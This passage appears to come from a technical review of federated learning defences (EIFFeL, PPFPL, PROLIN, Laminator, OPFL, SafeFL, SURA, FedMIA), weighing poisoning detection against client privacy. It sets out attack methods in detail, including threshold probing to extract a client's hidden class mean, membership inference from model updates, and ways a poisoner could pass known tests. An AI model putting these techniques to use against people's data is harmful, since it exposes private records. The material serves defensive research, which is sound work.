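*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) keeps submissions hidden but makes each client prove that its submission passes a test the server announced in advance. The test might require the submission to lie within a certain distance of a reference, and the server can use a small clean dataset to choose that distance. The test cannot compare a submission with those of other clients.

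EIFFeL is based on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. Suppose a client wants to share the number 7 among four parties so that any two of them can recover it. The client picks a random line that equals 7 at $x = 0$, such as $7 + 3x$, and gives each party one of its values at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. Any two parties can work out the line from their points and find its value at $x = 0$, but a single point is compatible with any secret.

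Now suppose another client shares the number 5 using $5 + 2x$, so the parties receive 7, 9, 11 and 13. If each party adds its two pieces, the results are 17, 22, 27 and 32. These lie on the line $12 + 5x$, so the parties can reveal the total, 12, without revealing 7 or 5. If the third party falsely reports 40 instead of 27, the other three points still lie on one line, which shows that 40 is the wrong value.

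EIFFeL does this with curves instead of lines, in four rounds:

1. Clients post public keys on a shared bulletin board, and the server posts the test.
2. Each client splits its submission into shares, along with a proof that the submission passes. It encrypts a share of each for every other client.
3. Clients check the shares they receive and flag bad ones. They then condense their shares of each proof into short summaries, which the server combines to find out who passed.
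4. Clients add up their shares of the submissions that passed, and the server recovers the total.

The proof turns the test into a series of additions and multiplications. The other clients can do the additions on their shares unaided, but multiplications are harder, so the client being tested supplies the results. It encodes the two inputs of every multiplication in polynomials $f$ and $g$, and the results in a polynomial $h$. If the results are right, $h = f \cdot g$ everywhere. The server announces a random point $r$ only after the client has distributed its shares, and the parties check whether $h(r) = f(r)\,g(r)$. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false proof is very unlikely to pass. In the experiments, the chance was about one in a trillion.

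The server learns only that an honest client's submission passed and whatever the honest clients' total reveals about that client. This holds even if the server breaks the rules and colludes with the malicious clients. The server also can't leave out an honest client unnoticed, because that client can show from the public record that it passed, and the others will then stop the protocol.

EIFFeL can remove bad submissions only if fewer than $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, so it tolerates up to 15 out of 50, or 32 out of 100. With more malicious clients than that, but fewer than half, it can detect bad submissions but can't remove them. Without removal, one client can block training by submitting something invalid every time. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that RoFL, an earlier system, has this weakness.

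A round took 2.4 seconds with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and submissions of 1,000 numbers. With 250 clients, it took 10.4 seconds. Communication is a bigger burden, at 132 MB per client for 10,000 numbers. To reduce this overhead, the researchers compressed model updates before testing them. On CIFAR-10, compressing 273,000 parameters into 10,000 numbers lowered accuracy by about 7%. On simpler datasets, four different tests worked about as well on hidden updates as on readable ones, against attacks that ranged from reversing an update to planting a backdoor.

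#### Using the same method for vetting

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested model updates, but clients could use the same method for class means. The example client's means contain 1,536 numbers, so checking 100 clients of that size should take only a few seconds. If the encoder is frozen, they need to be checked only once. The clients don't have to add noise to their individual means, so a shift of 0.5 would be easy to detect even in a class of 45.

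FedEDAuth's outlier test might work too. The client would have to share all 68,352 numbers in its embeddings. If communication and computing time grow in proportion to the amount of data shared, each client would need about 900 MB of communication and a minute and a half of computing, which a company might accept for a single check. The server would get the result without seeing any embeddings.

An attacker who knew the test, though, could poison its data up to the limit. As with FedEDAuth, a poisoner could also describe clean images and train on different ones.

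### PPFPL: comparing encrypted prototypes

*PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two servers so that it can compare a client with its peers, which EIFFeL can't do. Clients encrypt their prototypes with the public key of one server, the verifier, and send them to the other, the aggregator. The aggregator can't decrypt the prototypes, and the verifier, which has the private key, doesn't have the submissions. The encryption is homomorphic, so the aggregator can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers and obtain encrypted results.

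Each client first scales its prototype for every class to length 1, and the servers check that it has done so. This stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending a very long vector. The aggregator then averages the prototypes $c_m$ of a class to get $C$, and computes each prototype's cosine similarity to it:

$$s_m = \frac{c_m \cdot C}{\lVert C \rVert}$$

Prototypes that score below a threshold $\chi$ get zero weight in the global prototype, and the rest get more weight the higher they score.

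Zhang and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, each holding about three classes. Malicious clients either scrambled all their images or mislabeled all of them. The table shows the honest clients' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the scrambling attack.

| Malicious clients | No checks | Length check only | Length check and $\chi = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.97% | 81.66% | 83.59% |
| 20% | 79.53% | 81.61% | 83.57% |
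| 40% | 78.00% | 80.74% | 83.05% |

The checks help, but PPFPL does fairly well without them. Zhang and colleagues explain that each client relies mainly on its own data, and bad global prototypes affect only part of its training. PPFPL stayed accurate even when 80% of the clients were malicious, more because of this independence than because of the checks.

PPFPL's accuracy advantage over ShieldFL, an earlier encrypted system, was much larger when clients were more specialised. With 20% malicious clients, PPFPL was about 25 points more accurate when clients had three classes on average, but only about 7 points more accurate when they had six.

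The paper doesn't report how many malicious clients the check caught or how many honest ones it rejected. A threshold of 0 is also lenient, because a prototype fails only if it points more than 90 degrees away from the average. A standard ResNet-18, the type of network used for CIFAR-10, produces embeddings with no negative numbers, so no two of its prototypes can be that far apart. Even the strictest threshold tested, 0.5, allows angles of up to 60 degrees. Poisoning that rotated a prototype by 29 degrees, like the shift of 0.5 in the earlier example, would pass.

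The encrypted version of the rule also excludes the honest client with the lowest score when every client has passed. The aggregator raises every score below the threshold to the threshold, then multiplies all the scores by a secret random number before the verifier decrypts them. The verifier can't locate the threshold on this new scale, so it treats the lowest score as a failing one.

Researchers disagree about whether two independent servers are realistic. Zhang and colleagues argue that the law and the risk to their reputations would usually keep two well-known companies from colluding. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider the arrangement unrealistic because a company such as Meta would have to find an independent partner willing to do as much work as it does. This objection is weaker when an industry already has outside auditors, like the body that would run FedEDAuth's second server.

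### Functional encryption and newer designs

*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) avoids a second server by using functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one particular calculation on encrypted data but not the data itself. Clients encrypt their models and create the keys themselves. For each layer of a client's model, the server obtains a single number measuring how far the layer extends in the direction of the same layer in the shared model.

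The server groups clients by these numbers and always excludes the group whose members resemble each other least, even if every client is honest. A vetting system could use the same kind of key on class means. To look for flipped labels, for instance, it could measure how far a client's "authentic" mean has moved towards the usual counterfeit mean, and leave the rest of the 768 numbers hidden.

*Armadillo* (2025) focuses on making secure aggregation itself harder to disrupt. Its protocol produces a correct total even if up to a set fraction of clients misbehave, and designers can combine it with existing methods for checking submissions. *Armadillo* warns that such combinations need care, because some earlier protocols offer privacy against a malicious server, but nobody has proved that this privacy still holds once clients must also prove that their submissions are valid.

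### PROLIN: learning about one client from many totals

Secure aggregation hides a client within one total, but training produces many totals, usually from different groups of clients. Suppose the three distributors report in pairs. A and B have 13 counterfeits together, A and C have 7, and B and C have 10. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice A's count, so A has 5.

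Model updates change from round to round, so the server can't solve for them exactly. An earlier attack used regression to estimate each client's average update, then searched that estimate for signs of a particular record. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) introduced PROLIN, which first reduces each total to a single score.

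To look for a record, the server uses its own data to compute some updates from batches that contain the record and some from batches that don't. It then trains a detector $g$, a weighted sum of an update's parameters, to give higher scores to the first kind. Writing $\Delta_i$ for client $i$'s update and $S_r$ for the clients in round $r$, we have

$$g\Big(\sum_{i\in S_r}\Delta_i\Big) = \sum_{i\in S_r} g(\Delta_i)$$

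because the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. So each round gives the server one equation about the clients' scores. After enough rounds, it can estimate which clients hold the record.

To look for sabotage instead, the server trains the detector to distinguish honest updates from sabotaged ones. Kerkouche and colleagues call the server an adversary in the first case and an honest detector in the second, but the procedure is the same, so a system that allows one use risks allowing the other.

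Most of the experiments had 50 clients, 10 of which took part in each of 300 rounds. Five clients held the record or sabotaged their updates. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of guilty clients found with the share of accusations that are correct. Finding four of the five and wrongly accusing one other client gives an F1 of 80%.

| Task | Images per client | PROLIN's best F1 |
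|---|---|---|
| Find a record, MNIST | 20 | 86% |
| Find a record, Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 79% |
| Find clients that train to increase the error, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 76% |

The older method reached 100% in the last row, but PROLIN was more accurate overall. PROLIN's lowest result in any setting was 69%, compared with 56% for the older method.

PROLIN needs about twice as many rounds as there are clients. The server must also know who took part in each round and have data similar to the clients'. The clients had only 10 to 50 images each. The attack on records got weaker as their datasets grew, because a single record has less effect on an update from a larger dataset. Dataset size mattered much less for detecting sabotage. As with noisy prototypes, it is easier to check for misbehaviour without exposing individual records when clients have large datasets.

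PROLIN's disadvantage for vetting is that it identifies a bad client only after dozens of rounds, when the client may already have damaged the model. The sabotage in these tests was also crude. Kerkouche and colleagues leave backdoors to future work and note that a client could escape detection by misbehaving only occasionally.

Data summaries may be more vulnerable than updates. With a frozen encoder, a client's class sum is the same every time, so the server can recover every client's sum exactly from as many independent totals as there are clients. Clients should therefore contribute to only one total, over one fixed group. The attack also fails if the same clients take part in every round, because every total then covers the same group.

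### What still leaks

Even a pass or fail verdict reveals something about a client's data. An honest hospital with unusual patients may fail, and in EIFFeL everyone would see it on the public list of malicious clients. The hospital could run the test privately beforehand and withdraw if it failed, but others might guess why it withdrew.

Repeated verdicts reveal more than a single one because EIFFeL lets the server choose a new test each round. A server could measure a client's distance from the reference by adjusting the threshold each time to halve the range of possible distances. It could also test whether a client's mean leans towards a particular patient's scan, which would be a membership attack. Clients can see the test, but they can refuse it only if they recognise what it does.

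In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator proves that it compared the updates correctly and applied the threshold, without revealing to outsiders which clients it rejected or how many. The aggregator still knows which clients it rejected, but hiding this from outsiders makes it harder for attackers to learn the threshold.

The final total also leaks private data, though less than individual submissions do. If 50 clients each have 45 images in a class, the total covers 2,250 images. By the earlier formula, with 50 useful directions, a membership attack has an advantage of 0.40 against a typical client's exact mean and 0.06 against the combined mean. The attacker also wouldn't learn from the combined mean which client had the image. FedCGS also reveals the summed products, which by a rough calculation raises the advantage from 0.06 to about 0.2. But if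 only one hospital treats a rare disease, the total for that class is that hospital's own submission.

Collusion can defeat all of these protections. Distributors B and C can subtract their own counts from the total of 15 and learn A's, whatever encryption they use. In EIFFeL's experiments with 100 clients, the protocol was set up for 10 malicious ones, so any 11 clients could have pooled their shares and read every submission. PPFPL fails if its two servers cooperate, or if the trusted centre that issues the keys misuses them. All its clients also share one decryption key, and the aggregator holds every prototype encrypted under that key, so a single client could expose all the others by giving the aggregator the key.

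## Proving a property of the data instead of showing the data

Encryption can let a server check a client's class means without seeing them, but no check made before training can show that the client will train on the images it summarised. As with FedEDAuth, a distributor could summarise clean photographs and then train on scratched copies.

A submission is evidence about an update only if the client computed both from the same real data. Otherwise, a client could pass off clean photographs from the web as its own data, or describe one dataset and train on any other.

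The usual way to make these connections is with a commitment. The client runs its dataset through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Finding a different dataset with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the client can't swap the images later. It can then prove properties of the data with that fingerprint, first for vetting and again when it trains.

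### Attesting the make-up of a training set

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) ask how a company could show that, say, half the people in its training data were women without handing over the data. The company is the prover, and the verifier is a regulator or customer who gets the finished model but not the data. They want a method that keeps the data confidential, makes few mistakes, resists a cheating prover and is efficient. They test two methods and a combination of them.

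In the method that needs less computation, the verifier infers the share of women from the model itself. Using similar data of its own, it draws many training sets with different shares of women and trains a "shadow" model on each. A classifier then learns to recognise the required share from the parameters in a model's first layer. This is property inference, which is normally an attack but is done here with the owner's consent. In ordinary federated averaging, the server receives every client's model, so it could do the same without the client's consent.

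The table shows results for hand X-rays and US census records. The verifier set its threshold to accept 5% of models whose training data did not have the required share. Except when the required share was 0% or 100%, it counted any share within ten percentage points as a match.

| Data | Required share of women | Honest models accepted | Doctored models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 30% | 99% | 0% |
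| X-rays | 60% | 26% | 25% |
| Census | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Census | 50% | 14% | 22% |
| Census | 70% | 16% | 35% |

The method works well for very lopsided census data but poorly for balanced data, which is what a regulator would probably want to confirm.

The last column shows the results when the prover cheats by making small, carefully chosen changes to the first layer, then retraining the other layers to recover most of the lost accuracy. The classifier in these tests had already trained on doctored models. Without that training, it accepted every doctored model in some tests. Even with the training, it accepted up to 35% of doctored models, so it is hard to agree with Duddu and colleagues that the training makes the method robust.

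The other method is cryptographic. The prover splits its data into random-looking shares and sends them to two independent servers. Together the servers count the women and train the model, without either seeing a record. The verifier receives the trained model and the yes-or-no result of the count. The prover can't be one of the two servers, because it would hold one share of that result and could turn a "no" into a "yes" by flipping its share.

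This method's results are always correct for the data it receives, but it needs a lot of time and communication. The servers exchanged about 0.01 GB for the count, while training each model took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 GB of communication, even though the census model was a tiny network. Nearly all of the overhead therefore comes from linking the data to the model.

The combined method starts with inference and lets rejected provers appeal to the cryptographic check. For X-rays with a required share of 30%, only about 1% of honest provers would need to appeal. For census data with a required share of 50%, 86% would, so the verifier would save little. Alternatively, the verifier can set its threshold so that it rejects few honest provers, then run the cryptographic check on a random sample of those it accepts.

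### Laminator: signatures from protected hardware

The 2023 paper ruled out protected hardware because attackers can sometimes extract secrets from it. Two of its researchers later helped build *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which relies on such hardware. It uses enclaves, protected areas of a processor where a program can run without interference from the rest of the computer or the computer's owner. The processor can also sign a statement that a program with a particular fingerprint produced a particular output.

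Laminator connects a dataset to a model in three steps:

1. One enclave reads the dataset, computes a property such as the share of women, and signs the result together with the dataset's fingerprint.
2. Another enclave trains a model on the dataset and signs the fingerprints of the dataset and the model.
3. The verifier checks both signatures, confirms that the enclaves ran approved programs, and checks that the two dataset fingerprints match.

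Fingerprinting and signing added only 0.36% to 2.05% to the time Laminator needed to compute a property, and at most 0.32% to training time. These percentages are relative to the same program already running in an enclave, so they leave out any slowdown from the enclave itself. The program ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, and training the larger of two face classifiers on 11,852 small photographs took almost 11 hours. At that speed, 50 passes over the example client's 89 images would take about 24 minutes, or longer if the photographs were bigger. Duddu and colleagues plan to support graphics chips with built-in enclaves, which would be much faster.

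Laminator can attest to anything a Python program can compute. A distributor's enclave could therefore run the whole FedEDAuth test on its images, including the cluster score that needs every embedding, and release only a pass or fail result.

The server has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the signing keys, and whoever approved the programs, because a signature shows only that a program ran, not that it was written correctly. The system also fails if a client extracts a signing key from its own machine, because the client could then sign any statement. The Laminator paper acknowledges this risk, citing earlier attacks on Intel's enclaves, and leaves it to the manufacturers to address.

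### Proofs by clients that train together

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) lets organisations that jointly train a model under encryption prove to each other that their data passes agreed statistical tests, for example on its mean or variance. A further check confirms that the tested data is the data used in training. This check works only because all the training happens under encryption, which takes far more computing resources than letting each client train on its own machine.

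Newer work keeps the training local. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026), water treatment plants train a shared intrusion detector. A malicious plant might relabel recordings of real attacks as normal operation, so the detector learns to ignore such attacks. To prevent this, each plant has to prove that its sensor readings obey physical rules. For example, the water level in a tank has to match the flow in and out.

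The plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows of readings, and the server then picks 32 of them at random. The plant replies with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that at most one of the 32 rows breaks a rule without revealing anything else. The proof takes 12 seconds to produce and is 806 bytes long. Honest batches passed 98.5% of the time, and two kinds of poisoned batch failed 99.8% of the time.

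In those poisoned batches, more than 20% of the rows broke a rule. If only 5% did, the batch would pass about half the time. An attacker who knows the rules can also adjust the poisoned readings until they comply. In the main experiment, 38 of 60 such batches passed the full check, which covers every row. But the adjustments weakened the poison, so the check still removed 78% of the damage on average across five ways of combining updates.

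Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge that a plant can commit to honest readings but train on different ones. They suggest that the server could rerun a few randomly chosen training rounds on data that the plants reveal for this purpose.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a client can prove that its update came from the training data it committed to, without revealing that data. Before training, each client commits to its training examples by fingerprinting each one with a secret random number mixed in, so that nobody else can fingerprint a candidate image and look for a match. In each round, the client also commits to its update before the system chooses which updates to audit. For an audited update, the client sends shares of its training data to a committee, which repeats the calculation under encryption. Encrypted arithmetic rounds numbers differently from a graphics chip, so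 the results never match exactly, and the committee accepts differences up to a limit measured beforehand on honest runs. A client that fails the audit loses a deposit.

In tests on three models, this check rejected every tampered update and no honest ones. Auditing all 5,000 updates to a very small model took 32 minutes, while auditing 1% of them took about 19 seconds. At the 1% rate, however, a client that cheats in a single round has a 1% chance of being caught, rising to 63% if it cheats in 100 rounds. The deposit therefore has to be large enough to deter a client that expects not to be caught. Su and colleagues base their example on the computing cost a lazy client would save, and note that the gains from deliberate sabotage are harder to estimate.

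A vetting system could combine the two approaches by having the client prove that its committed data looks normal and the committee check that the client's updates come from that data. Each proof would also need to specify its round, as in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, so that a client can't reuse an old proof.

Some proofs, such as EIFFeL's, cover only the model or the update. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove that their models reach a claimed accuracy on public data. A model with a backdoor could pass that test.

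### What a single yes or no discloses

Suppose a server publishes a reference mean $r$ and a threshold $\tau$ for a class, and a client proves that the mean $\hat\mu$ of its committed images satisfies

$$\lVert \hat\mu - r \rVert \le \tau$$

The server learns only whether this is true.

Checking the distance takes little arithmetic, but proving that the embeddings came from the committed images is much harder because a vision transformer performs billions of multiplications per image. The client could commit to the embeddings instead, but then it could make them up. An enclave avoids this problem by running the encoder itself.

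Chang and colleagues point out that every such test leaks one bit, and leave open how to measure the loss of privacy. One bit is the most an answer can reveal on average, but one answer can reveal much more than the other. If 95% of honest clients pass, the server learns only 0.07 bits from a "yes" but 4.3 bits from a "no", which places an honest client among the most unusual 5%.

Even a one-bit answer can seriously harm privacy if the server chooses the question. The best membership attack on an exact mean tests only whether the mean is shifted towards a patient's scan by more than a set amount. For a class of 45 images with 50 useful directions, that one answer gives the server the attack's full membership advantage of 0.40. The client is protected only if it refuses questions about anything other than an agreed reference.

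### Narrowing down the hidden value

As with EIFFeL's tests, a server that can keep changing the threshold can work out the distance. Suppose the true distance is 0.37 and the server knows it lies between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Answer | The distance must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | yes | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | no | 0.3125 and 0.375 |

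Each answer halves the range, so ten answers give the distance to within 0.001 and twenty to within a millionth.

The distance from a single reference doesn't show in which direction the mean has moved. But if the server can change the reference too, it can measure the distance from the population mean $\mu$ and then from the embedding $z$ of a particular patient's scan. Subtracting the squares gives

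$$\lVert \hat\mu-\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\mu-z\rVert^2 = 2\,(z-\mu)^\top(\hat\mu-\mu) - \lVert z-\mu\rVert^2$$

The server has $z$ and $\mu$, so it can use about 40 answers to work out how far the client's mean is shifted towards the patient. If the test uses the Mahalanobis distance, the result is exactly the evidence needed for the best membership attack.

With 769 well-chosen references, the server could solve for all 768 numbers in the mean. At 20 answers each, this takes 15,380 answers, each of which looks harmless on its own. If each proof took 12 seconds, as in the water system, the client's computer would reveal its exact class mean in about two days.

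One remedy is to allow only one test per dataset, but the server and the client each have reason to want the other to commit first. If the client knows the test in advance, it can choose data that just passes. HOLMES therefore makes organisations load their data before they see the tests, and any organisation that drops out and asks to start again has to use the same data. But if the server sees the commitments first, it could design a test aimed at one client. The server could avoid both problems by publishing a fingerprint of its test before the clients commit to their data and revealing the test afterwards.

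The client could also add noise to its distance before comparing it with the threshold. The proof would have to cover the noise too, and both sides would have to contribute to the random numbers behind it, because otherwise a poisoner could choose noise that let it pass. As with noisy means, each further answer would use up more of the client's privacy budget.

### True proofs about wrong labels

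A proof about a dataset shows what the dataset contains, but not whether its contents are true. In the cryptographic method for attesting the share of women, the servers count the entries marked "female". With the hand X-rays, a prover could change "male" to "female" in enough records to pass, and the servers would train exactly the same model as before, because the patient's sex is recorded separately from the image and the model learns only from the image. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a prover could submit different data from what it claims to hold, but argue that this does no harm because the servers train the model on whatever data passed the check. That argument doesn't hold here, because the altered entries aren't used in training. The less accurate method, inference from the model, might catch the change because it doesn't rely on the written record.

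Poisoned labels cause the same problem. If a client flips some labels before committing to its data, every later proof is consistent with the flipped labels. No attack with flipped labels succeeded in OPFL's tests, but in those tests the clients trained on different labels from the ones they had committed to. If a client had committed to the flipped labels, the committee would have repeated the same calculation and accepted the update. Su and colleagues state that their system doesn't address this kind of poisoning.

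A test on class means would catch only some of the mislabelling. Suppose the typical embeddings of authentic and counterfeit chips are a distance of 1 apart. If 6 of the 45 chips labelled authentic are really counterfeit, the class mean moves by about 0.13. The mean of a correctly labelled class of that size can move by as much as 0.15 by chance, so a threshold that lets honest clients pass would let this client pass too.

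The water plant results depend heavily on the test's rules. Recordings of real attacks are genuine sensor readings, and only the label "normal" is false. With five physical rules, 24 of 60 poisoned batches passed the full check without any adjustment, but only 3 did with nine rules. A recorded attack that breaks no rule will always pass, and Nijsse and colleagues say that detecting such data requires evidence of where it came from.

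Laminator allows an outside body to sign a certificate for a dataset's fingerprint, stating for example where the data came from. The verifier can then combine the certificate with the enclave's signatures. For chips, an auditor could examine the parts, confirm which are counterfeit, and sign the labelled photographs. The server's operator would then have good reason to believe the labels without seeing any of the images, although the auditor would have seen all of them.

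## Vetting by model updates instead of data summaries

In each round of federated averaging, every participating client sends the server a trained model. If the server can recognise poisoning in those models, it may not need embeddings, class statistics or proofs about the data. Checking the models could also catch a client that describes clean data but trains on poisoned data, because the client still has to send the model it trained.

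### SafeFL: testing each model on synthetic images

The server could run each client's model on clean images of its own and reject models that do badly. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, object that the server doesn't know what the clients' data looks like, so it can't collect suitable images. In their system, SafeFL, the server makes its own test data from the history of the shared model:

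1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with k-means and averages only the largest group. It stores the shared model from each round.
2. It then creates 100 synthetic examples. It picks a stored model at random, trains it on these examples for 15 steps, and compares the result with the model stored 15 rounds later. It adjusts the images and labels to make the two more alike, and repeats this at least 5,000 times.
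3. In every later round, it measures each client model's loss (how wrong its predictions are) on the synthetic examples.

The synthetic images don't have to resemble the clients' data. They only have to give honest and malicious models different losses.

SafeFL has two rules for deciding which losses are too high. The median rule accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. The cluster rule groups similar losses and accepts the clients in the largest group. If five clients have losses of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the median rule rejects the last two, while the cluster rule should reject only the last.

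Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image collections with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. The six main attacks included backdoors, attempts to ruin the model's accuracy, and combinations of the two. The cluster rule classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly, and backdoors worked on at most 6% of the targeted test images. When there were no attackers, the rule accepted at least 98% of clients. Its accuracy was 100% against label flipping, which the FedEDAuth paper did not test.

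The results for the median rule are hard to believe. With 30 malicious clients among 100, a rule that rejects half of the clients must wrongly reject at least 20 honest ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%, but the paper reports 87% to 100%. The columns for false positives and false negatives also seem to be swapped, because the reported accuracies match these columns only if the "false positives" are malicious clients that passed.

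The cluster rule did well with unusual honest clients, and such clients could be a serious problem for FedEDAuth. When each client had only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the rule classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly, compared with 65% to 92% for seven other detectors. At 92%, it still makes eight wrong decisions per round among 100 clients. SafeFL limits the harm by ignoring a flagged client for that round only.

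### SURA: making each model unlearn ten images

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called SURA that needs only ten clean, labelled images. The server mixes each client's model with a little of the round's average update and measures the mixed model's loss on the ten images. It then trains that model for 12 steps to do worse on them and measures the loss again. SURA treats an unusually large rise in loss as a sign of a backdoor.

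Let $v_i$ be the rise for client $i$, $m$ the median rise in that round, and $d$ the median distance from $m$. The client's score is

$$z_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_i - m}{1.4826\,d}\right)$$

The constant puts the score in units of standard deviations if the rises follow a bell curve. If five clients have rises of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0, then $m = 1.2$ and $d = 0.1$. The fourth client scores 0.7 and the fifth scores 5.4. The server rejects any client that scores above 2.03. Kim and colleagues set this threshold beforehand so that about 2% of scores exceeded it in trial runs with only honest clients.

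Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the network's internal signals. The 12 steps change these averages differently for each client, which makes the losses harder to compare. SURA therefore resets the averages to the shared model's values before the second measurement. In one comparison, the reset reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 29% to 0.83%.

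The main test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 20 clients whose data had very uneven mixes of those classes. Four of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their images where the attack allowed it. The table shows how often each backdoor worked after 100 rounds.

| Attack | Method | No defence | SURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a trigger to training images | 99.69% | 0.38% |
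| DBA | Splits the trigger among several clients | 99.20% | 0.25% |
| Neurotoxin | Changes parameters that honest clients rarely change | 97.70% | 0.51% |
| Scaling | Enlarges the malicious update | 99.90% | 0.35% |
| PGD | Keeps the malicious model close to the shared one | 99.76% | 0.31% |
| LIE | Makes changes small enough to look like normal variation | 99.68% | 1.36% |

The average with SURA was 0.53%, close to the 0.29% that a server could achieve if it knew who the attackers were and excluded them. An earlier unlearning detector, MASA, did slightly better (0.35%) with 500 images but failed with ten (80.14%). SURA rejected 95.2% of malicious updates and 1.65% of honest ones. About 19 of the 400 malicious updates in a run got through, too few to establish the backdoor.

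SURA did much worse on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the same type of network that FedEDAuth's clients train. With the old settings and threshold, backdoors worked 26.13% of the time on average, which was still better than MASA's 48.65% with 500 images. Recalibrating might help, but it would require trial runs with clients known to be honest. The ten images also have to stay secret. An attacker who had them and could adjust both the size and direction of its update succeeded 94.91% of the time, compared with 0.37% for one who didn't have them.

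Both detectors compare clients with the majority, so they could fail if most clients were malicious. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL with up to 40% malicious clients.

These results weaken the case for FedEDAuth's embeddings when the server can already inspect individual models. Lodge and colleagues compared FedEDAuth only with simpler defences such as trimmed mean and Krum, so it is unclear whether the embeddings would catch anything that SafeFL or SURA would miss.

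### FedMIA: using the other clients as a comparison

Inspecting individual models also carries a privacy risk. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how a server that follows the protocol can use clients' updates to find out whether one client trained on a particular image.

The server first works out how the shared model would have to change to fit the image better. This direction is the image's gradient, $g^t$ in round $t$. A client that trained on the image will have moved its model slightly in that direction, so the server computes the cosine similarity between the gradient and each client's update $I_k^t$:

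$$M_k^t = \frac{\langle I_k^t,\, g^t\rangle}{\lVert I_k^t\rVert\,\lVert g^t\rVert}$$

One similarity on its own means little, because some images resemble everybody's data. The other clients provide a comparison. If no two clients hold the same image, at most one of the others can have trained on it. The server discards any extreme values among their similarities and fits a bell curve to the rest, with mean $\mu^t$ and standard deviation $\sigma^t$. It then calculates what share of the curve lies below the target client's similarity and averages this share over all $T$ rounds:

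$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi\!\left(\frac{M_{\text{target}}^t-\mu^t}{\sigma^t}\right)$$

If the other clients' similarities average 0.010 in one round with a standard deviation of 0.005, a client with a similarity of 0.020 gets a score of 0.98 for that round. A client that didn't train on the image should average about 0.5 over many rounds if its data resembles the other clients' data.

The main experiments had ten clients and 300 rounds. DermNet is a collection of skin disease photographs.

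| Model and data | Members caught at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.98% | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68.74% | 0.89 |
| AlexNet, DermNet | 62.27% | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, DermNet | 31.80% | 0.62 |
| Image generator, Tiny-ImageNet | 4.50% | 0.59 |
| Image generator, CIFAR-100 | 3.00% | 0.62 |

These are high detection rates at a very low false positive rate. If the CIFAR-100 rates held for the example client, a server that tested 10,000 images, including all 89 of the client's, would find about 60 of the client's images and wrongly flag about ten others. Detection rates were much lower for image generators, possibly in part because those clients shared only learned prompts instead of whole models.

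The attack stayed about as strong, or became stronger, as clients' datasets grew from 500 to 5,000 images, whereas the exposure from an exact class mean falls as the class grows. The attack also got stronger when clients had more uneven mixes of classes, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this is partly because the task becomes easier. If a client has only one class, the label alone rules out most non-members.

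Adding noise to the updates or sending only part of them did not stop the attack without a large loss of accuracy. Secure aggregation stops it by hiding individual updates, but SafeFL and SURA need access to those updates.

### Servers learn more than other clients do

*An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) compares what different insiders can learn. The attack measures how strongly a record would change the last layer of the model. The change tends to be smaller for records the model has already trained on than for other records, and the gap widens over the training rounds. The attacker learns to recognize this gap by training its own model on similar data, which a vetting server may already have in its reference set.

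With three participants holding 10,000 CIFAR-100 images each, a server that followed the protocol had an AUC of 0.95. A malicious server, which secretly averaged the target's model only with its own, reached 0.97. A participant, which sees only the shared model, reached 0.78 and couldn't tell which of the others had the record. A corrected version of an older attack had AUCs of 0.93, 0.97 and 0.82 in the same three cases.

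The gap nearly disappeared on shopping records, where the three AUCs were 0.73, 0.74 and 0.73. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez suggest that large image networks preserve more information about individual records, which a server is better able to exploit.

They also report an attribute attack with an AUC of 0.93, in which the server infers whether a tumour's measured area is large or small. This is weak evidence of leakage from training, because the attacker knows the record's other measurements, including radius and perimeter, and could estimate the area from those without seeing any model.

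### Does one summary leak less than many updates?

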